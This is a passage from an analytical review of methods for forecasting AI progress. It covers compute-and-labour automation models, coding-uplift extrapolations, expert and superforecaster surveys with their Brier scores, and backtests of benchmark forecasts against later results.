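L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI does half the tasks, researchers can concentrate on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling their number. When AI does 90% of the tasks, the effect is the same as having ten times as many researchers. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find.

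The second equation gives the automated share:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is the sigmoid, C × S is effective compute, E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. Kwa assumed that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. If 1/v is 3, going from 50% to 99% takes roughly a millionfold increase in effective compute. Kwa assumed that at the beginning of 2026 compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold together. At that pace, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years.

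Across all the simulations, the median date for 99% automation was in 2032, and the date depended mostly on v and β. In this model, AI never automates everything, and growth never becomes superexponential on its own. METR still reports 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, so the prediction of very powerful AI within a decade does not depend on the most disputed assumption in the larger model. The exact year is much less reliable, because Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the project and describes the parameters as educated guesses.

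### Coding uplift as the anchor

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also stopped using the time horizon as its main anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the part due to AI is uplift minus 1, which they expect to grow exponentially.

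For example, if uplift is 1.5, uplift minus 1 is 0.5. If this doubles every six months, it grows to 1, 2 and then 4 over 18 months, which brings uplift to 5.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the simple extrapolation gives May 2028.

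Uplift has an advantage over the time horizon because the forecast depends much less on the chosen target. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median value, adds only three and a half months. The full model uses today's uplift and its growth rate to set the shape of the automation curve, then finds the effective compute at which AI can do all of the coding. Growth in uplift speeds up as that point approaches.

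Nobody has measured uplift well. METR's study of early 2026 found an uplift factor of 1.04 to 1.2. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, the true figure was probably higher, because some developers refused to take part, or held back particular tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much they get done. As an alternative, METR has used transcripts of 5,305 of its own staff's Claude Code sessions to estimate an upper limit on the gains.

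Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, reported an average uplift of 4. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and employees of an AI company may do so more than others. The choice between these figures has a large effect on the forecast. The table keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates and counts from August 2026:

| Uplift today | Doublings to reach 20 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
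| 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | spring 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |

The evidence on how fast uplift is growing is also weak. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply that uplift minus 1 doubles about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the company's earlier trend. If employees always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct and only the starting point is wrong. But employees may well have become more enthusiastic about agents as the agents improved, and if that made them exaggerate more, the trend is also too steep.

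The forecasters' third anchor is revenue. They relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. It is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

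All three anchors gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and used the same model to turn each anchor into a date. The forecasters' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

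### The November 2026 update

The forecast dates moved again less than three months later, after METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from that assessment that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

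Making engineers 1.7 times as productive would speed up AI progress by much less than a factor of 1.7, because labour is only one input to research. In METR's simpler model, with α at 0.25, raising research output by a factor of 1.7 through labour alone takes about eight times as much labour.

The forecasters kept the AI Futures Model's parameters but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because this implied slower growth since then. Simpler extrapolations mostly fell in the second half of 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

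| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The change in the last row is bigger than it looks because the Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone. Kokotajlo's August median for that milestone was around the end of 2028.

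Shorter forecasts are a reasonable response to the new evidence, but the February date is fragile. When a model gives an observation a probability below 4%, its structure may be wrong as well as its parameters, and filtering the simulations corrects only the parameters. A search for the cause reached no firm conclusion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shifted strongly towards earlier automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

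### Data and interpretability

Outsiders can estimate some of the inputs to these models, such as compute, staff numbers and time horizons. Data on the most informative inputs, uplift and the speed of research inside AI companies, come from the companies or from evaluators they give access to. Other inputs have hardly any data behind them. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters are based on empirical data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The available check on one assumption about research taste was a survey with 12 responses.

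Kwa considers it infeasible to backtest the simpler model because it mainly models the effect of AI automating research, and AI automated very little research before 2025.

The milestones are easier to understand than points on a capability index. Most people can picture a company that would rather lose its engineers than its coding agents, although it may be hard to tell from outside when a company has reached that point. Readers can also see the model's assumptions and change them on the project's website. Someone who thinks ideas are getting harder to find faster than the model assumes can adjust that parameter and see how the forecast date changes. However, few readers can form a view on 33 parameters. For most purposes the three-number uplift calculation is better, because a reader can check it by hand and easily see which number is weakest.

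Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have also been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A government limit or an agreed pause would therefore delay the milestones without showing that the model was wrong.

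## Asking experts and forecasters

The AI Futures Project's forecasters use their judgement to adjust their model's dates for factors it leaves out. Surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets use human judgement for the whole forecast.

People can weigh evidence that no dataset contains. An engineer who has spent a week watching a new agent recover from its own mistakes has evidence of its abilities that may not show up in benchmark scores for months. People can also answer questions for which no benchmark exists. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) estimated how much AI might speed up its own development and how that would affect society. Finally, people can estimate the probability that a trend will break, whereas a fitted curve assumes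 that it will continue. In January 2026, for example, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of the year.

### From a question to a score

Forecasters need a question precise enough that everybody will later agree on the answer, and small details of the resolution rule can matter a lot. One question on the open forecasting platform Metaculus asked about scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and excluded models that used a calculator. In mid-2023, the highest score without a calculator was 69.6%. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code, and readers of Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) argued about whether that score counted.

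Each participant then gives a probability or, for a numerical question, a range of values with probabilities. The organisers combine the answers, often by taking the median, because one extreme answer hardly affects it. If five people forecast time horizons of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40 hours, the median is 3 hours and the average is 10.4 hours.

Once the outcome is known, the organisers can score the forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

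Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A survey by the website AI Digest, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, provides a real case. It asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025:

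| Risk area | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Raised | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Raised | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Raised | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and most of that score comes from the second question. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category in April.

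The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by answering 70%. Answering 90% or 50% instead worsens the expected score to 0.25. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann report in the *International Journal of Forecasting* that the original research on superforecasters used Brier scores to pick out the top 2% of participants.

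### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people used the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores for June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. These were the forecasts and results for the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
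|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best score on MATH had been 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters had not expected 50% until 2025.

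Timing makes the miss on MATH look worse than it was. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. But good forecasters would have left room for such a jump, and a better-paid group left little more. Steinhardt had paid that group about $2,500 to forecast MATH in 2026, and even for that year it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3%.

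After the second year, Steinhardt ranked five sets of forecasts. Metaculus and Steinhardt's own forecasts roughly tied for first. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came third, and the superforecasters in the same tournament came fourth. The XPT was a 2022 contest in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other. Hypermind came last. Its median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

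The ranking was provisional because it covered only two benchmarks and the XPT's questions were about 2024, but later results bore out the order of the XPT's two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* how much probability each had given to the scores that models actually reached:

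| Benchmark | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

### LEAP

The same institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, so more than half of them study the effects of AI rather than build it.

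Wave 8, from April and May 2026, asked about agents directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

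The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which met the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly met the other two. The experts' second answer also looks too late. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes only 1.4 doublings, or about ten months even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

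The same wave also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which no benchmark measures. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel itself votes to resolve the question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. Headlines tend to report only the year. Combining the two medians gives a chance of about 40% (half of 80%) that most panelists will agree by 2050.

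*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* report the next two waves, which covered the possible harms and benefits of AI.

Survey results are easy to misread. An early LEAP survey asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a respondent who felt certain that about 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also give that answer, even if they thought it almost impossible that the panel as a whole would. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains the mistake, and the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Wording can also change the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues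 note that different framings of the same definition can move the date people give by 10 to 15 years.

### How LEAP's questions came out

Todd, a member of the panel, scored some of its forecasts in October 2026. The results in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) include these:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd; most panelists were lower) | 94% by September 2026 |
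| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd; well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All four forecasts were too low, but the list exaggerates the bias. In October, a forecast for the end of December can be proven too low but not too high, because the figure could still rise before the deadline. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may yet prove too high. Still, scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro exceeded the forecasts by such wide margins that timing can't be the whole explanation.

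AI seems to have advanced faster in mathematics than most experts expected. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although Todd notes that nobody had formally validated the result by October and that doing so could take several years.

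The AI Digest survey is a fairer test, because all its deadlines have passed. Its 421 respondents forecast the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

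These are good forecasts, although some respondents already knew o3's results, which had raised the top FrontierMath score to 24%. They missed badly only on Cybench, partly because many expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous. The AI Digest respondents were right about the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, while most LEAP panelists, forecasting months later, expected a lower score than that at the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

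### Who forecasts best

Experts have mostly forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than superforecasters, as the XPT results suggest. Todd also finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. The gap may be closing, since in Wave 8 the superforecasters' predicted date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts'.

Open forecasting platforms generally do well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four of them. The platforms' probabilities mostly matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI questions seem to be harder for them. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* gives an average score of 0.70 for numerical AI questions, compared with 2.17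 for all numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better).

Some individuals have done better than most groups. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes their success to trusting straight lines on logarithmic charts, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly described chatbots learning to write notes to themselves and then becoming agents, but most of its political forecasts failed. Such records are somewhat weaker evidence of skill than they seem, because many people made forecasts about AI in those years and the ones who turned out to be right became famous for it.

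### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra finished third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, so the forecast that followed is a good test of what a skilled individual can do. On 14 January 2026, the best measured agent was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because growth had looked faster recently, but couldn't tell whether this would last. The 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th around 40.

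Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after its predecessor. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 5 March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative. Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, provided that a horizon that long could still be measured.

Doubling times explain the change. Going from 12 hours to 24 takes one doubling, and ten months remained. Even at seven months per doubling, the horizon would have reached about 32 hours. Reaching 100 hours in that time takes three doublings, or one every 3.3 months, close to the 89-day doubling time METR had found for models since 2024.

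Both forecasts were therefore extrapolations from quantitative data. They relied on judgement only to choose which of two trends to extend and how much to trust a noisy measurement. Cotra's colleagues seem to have worked similarly. A comment on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* cites a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave a 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours. These figures imply a median close to Cotra's 24 hours, but the agreement is hardly independent support because everyone was looking at the same chart.

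The outcome will probably fall between Cotra's two forecasts. METR's November update put the newest agents' time horizon at about 40 hours, the 80th percentile of the January forecast. If they reached that level in early October and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be around 70 hours at the end of December. Cotra gave too little weight to the recent trend in January and may have relied too heavily on one model in the revision.

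Cotra's accuracy varied more where no trend line was available. An August review of ten other January predictions found that AI progress was well ahead of expectations in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Agents were still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which Cotra had given a 20% chance of happening that year.

### Objections and replies

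Other people can't reproduce a forecaster's intuition the way they can refit a curve. Asking for written reasons helps less than one might hope. The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey came with only 33 explanations, and Epoch AI found 22 of them too vague to show which measure of revenue the forecaster meant. Written reasons are more useful when they are specific. Steinhardt published a list of likely sources of improvement on MATH and could check it a year later. Most of them had happened, but the list had left out the effect of training larger models on more data.

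A panel's outlook may also determine its answer. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts but were about as accurate as the rest. Outlook probably matters much more for distant questions, because forecasters won't soon learn whether they were wrong. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The median forecast of such a group therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers invite.

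People may also update too slowly. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the best time horizon more than tripled. This isn't clear evidence of slow updating, because someone who had expected that growth had no reason to change their answer. Forecasts in other surveys have moved a great deal. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date that AI researchers gave for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

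The best-supported objection is that forecasters systematically underestimate AI, as they did in Steinhardt's contest, the XPT and LEAP. But the bias isn't uniform. Participants in the Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and the AI Digest respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified.

Todd traces the low forecasts to two correctable mistakes. One was assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. The other was thinking in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look tiny. In logits, that rise is 0.71, almost as large as the 0.81 rise from 10% to 20%. Todd reports more accurate forecasts after correcting both mistakes. Correcting them seems better than adding a fixed amount to every forecast, which would have made the SWE-bench Verified forecast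 less accurate.

Hiring a team of superforecasters also takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, as Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), and AI systems now do the same work almost as well or better. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. A larger team of all 274 AI forecasters lost by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes risk estimates made entirely by language models, which it introduced in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). But AI forecasters have erred in the same direction as people when predicting the progress of AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize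 Problem that year.

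## How the methods have scored in backtests and against later results

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues compared one-step and two-step forecasts on the same models, benchmarks and dates. Of the six paths they tested, two predict a benchmark score directly from release date or scaled training compute. The other four first predict PC-1 or an Elo rating, then convert it to a benchmark score.

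The 38 models all had public weights and came out between March 2023 and September 2024. Each had an Elo rating and scores on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The benchmarks cover instruction following, mixed reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning about long stories, and general knowledge (MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU). None of the six tests an agent, because in each the model only answers questions.

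The researchers tested each method in three rounds, each time using all the older models to predict how a newer group would perform (a design called expanding windows).

### Known scores and forecast scores

They first tested how well each measure predicts a benchmark score when the forecaster already knows the new model's value on that measure. They calculated PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting, so that PC-1 would not already include the score being predicted.

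| Measure | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute (logarithm) | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

An error of 0.068 is 6.8 percentage points. Release date was the least accurate predictor because this test included models of all sizes. In September 2024, for example, Meta released a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that scored 17% on MMLU-Pro, and Alibaba released a Qwen model with 72 billion that scored 56%. A curve based only on release dates would have predicted nearly the same score for both.

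A forecaster doesn't know the PC-1 of a future model, so the researchers also tested each path from beginning to end, this time counting only errors on frontier models.

| Path to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date was a much better predictor at the frontier, which excludes the small models that had made it less accurate. Adding an intermediate step also reduced the date forecast's error, by about a quarter with Elo and about a third with PC-1.

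With compute as the input, going through PC-1 reduced the error only slightly, and going through Elo increased it by two-thirds. The path from compute through Elo was the worst of the six, even though its first step had fit past data closely. All four straight lines from an input to a general score explained more than 91% of the variation among frontier models, so a close fit did not guarantee a good forecast.

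Neither compute nor Elo can be the whole cause, because each did reasonably well in other combinations. Part of the failure may come from one outlier, Dolly, an early Databricks model. Its Elo rating of 822 was 166 points below that of the next weakest model. It also had the least scaled compute in the oldest group, which made it a frontier point on the compute path. A rough recalculation from the published data suggests that Dolly alone doubles the slope of the first line from compute to Elo. It has no such effect on the date path, because an earlier model with a higher rating keeps it off the frontier.

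### Why the researchers used the second-best path

Pimpale and colleagues made their agent forecasts from release dates through Elo because Elo ratings cover far more closed models than PC-1 does. This method came second in the backtest, but it was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The weaker part of the reasoning is the assumption that a path that works for question-answering will also work for agents. The researchers' own agent results give some reason to doubt it. People liked the answers of GPT-4o mini and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about equally, giving them Elo ratings of 1,274 and 1,268. But in the same plain scaffold, GPT-4o mini solved 7.8% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 26.9%. On Cybench they solved 5% and 15%.

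The curve from Elo to benchmark score could also bias the forecasts downwards. It uses all models, so it gives the score of a typical model with a given rating, but the best agents are likely to do unusually well for their rating.

### How little the backtest could show

The backtest contains very few frontier models, so one unusual result can change the ranking of the six paths. Of the models released after January 2024, only four set a new record on MMLU-Pro, and none did on the test of reasoning about long stories.

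The test periods were also short: some lasted only two months, and together they covered about nine. Over such periods, a forecaster could do quite well by predicting no progress. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that always repeating the best earlier score would have given an error of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on how one averages, compared with 8.2 points for the best path. The backtest is therefore reasonable evidence that some paths are worse than others, but weak evidence that even the best one can predict progress.

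### The agent forecasts for January 2026

The forecasts for agents were a harder test because they extended almost a year ahead, on benchmarks where agents were improving fast. The low-elicitation forecasts assumed the researchers' own plain scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecasts the best public scaffolds. According to Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), some of the researchers already thought the estimates were too conservative because they left out recent gains from run-time computation.

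The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's scores for models released by the end of 2025. The last column shows when the forecast curve reaches the actual score. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score for January 2026 and the date a higher score (90%, or 1 on RE-Bench) would be reached. The curve between those two points is a straight line in logits.

| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Reported by then | When the curve reaches that score |
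|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | autumn 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 77% (different scaffold) | early 2027 |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | mid-2026 |
| Cybench, low | 55% | no close match | – |
| RE-Bench, low | 0.73 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) | mid-2027 |

Agents were therefore a few months behind the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified, about half a year ahead on Cybench and well over a year ahead on RE-Bench. Respondents to the AI Digest survey made almost the same errors on the first two benchmarks but were much closer on RE-Bench.

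Only the high-elicitation results allow a fairly direct comparison. The forecasts were for the best public score with any scaffold, which was the 80.9% Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The 82% on Cybench is also comparable because the agents had to complete each exercise without guidance through its subtasks.

The low-elicitation forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified was almost certainly too low. Testing the low-elicitation forecasts exactly would require running new models in the old, plain scaffold, with its limit of 50 messages. For SWE-bench Verified, the closest available results come from evaluators who use the same setup for many models. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77%. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a smaller version of the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold made for software repair. Both setups may help a model more than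 the old scaffold did, but that difference would have to account for about 20 points for the forecast to be right.

The RE-Bench result has a different problem because it averages only five of the seven tasks that the forecast covered. The benchmark's makers thought the highest achievable score ranged from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another, so leaving out two tasks could change the average noticeably in either direction. The 1.13 also came from Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The gap of 0.4 is too large to attribute confidently to the missing tasks.

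### Whether the benchmarks were still valid

SWE-bench Verified was still a standard benchmark at the end of 2025, and Anthropic often put it first in its announcements, but its upper range was already in doubt. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and found that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the full set. For the forecast of 87% to be right, a single agent had to solve as many problems as all of those models combined.

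An agent passed the forecast level of 87% about three months after the forecast date. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% on 16 April 2026, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos at 93.9%. These scores are hard to trust, however, because OpenAI's audit suggested that an honest agent might never pass about a sixth of the problems. If so, any score above roughly 84% probably includes some remembered fixes or lucky guesses about what the hidden tests require. The forecast may therefore have come true partly because the benchmark had leaked.

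Scores on Cybench and RE-Bench still had room to rise. The best agent on Cybench scored 82%, and the score of 1.13 on RE-Bench was well below the estimated maximum. Both benchmarks also had fewer known faults than SWE-bench Verified, which is a reason to take the forecasts' underestimates on them seriously.

The researchers also gave wide ranges. Their 95% interval for when an agent would match the human expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so the result fell inside the interval but near its early end. An interval of almost eight years is likely to contain the result, but it is of little use for planning. The intervals for all three benchmarks left more room for delay than for early arrival, but progress on Cybench and RE-Bench came early.

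### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), comparing the pace of each result with the pace the scenario predicted. Overall, the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Actual |
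|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest competitors | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the scenario came out, and it then rose by only a fifth of the predicted amount. The scenario's descriptions were more accurate. It correctly predicted that agents would be advertised as personal assistants but used by few people, while specialised coding agents began to change programmers' work.

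The overall figure depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. They deserve credit for choosing the method that made their own scenario look less accurate.

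Two categories show how uncertain the grade is. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. Coding uplift grew during the year but was behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of its early-2025 level. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project conceded that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

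Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would move the stretch from full automation of coding to superintelligence from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the range would be August 2027 to the end of 2028. The grade is a weaker measure of the forecasters' own expectations, because the scenario was faster than some of them believed likely. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's median date for human-level AI was around 2031 at one point in 2025, which implies somewhat slower progress than AI 2027 describes.

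Nine months is also a short time to test a model of AI development. Cotra's 2020 report and Davidson's later model can be checked over a longer period. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, finds that both came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. It also finds that their estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, since they assumed 30% a year and the actual rate was 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows less than 4-fold at 30% a year and more than 240-fold at 200%.

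Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Later research found that efficiency improves much more slowly on easy tasks like AlexNet's than at the frontier. Cotra had named algorithmic progress as the least certain part of the estimate. Because the forecast depended so heavily on this figure, an error in it could put the date off by decades even if the rest of the model was nearly right.

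### The time-horizon trend after 2025

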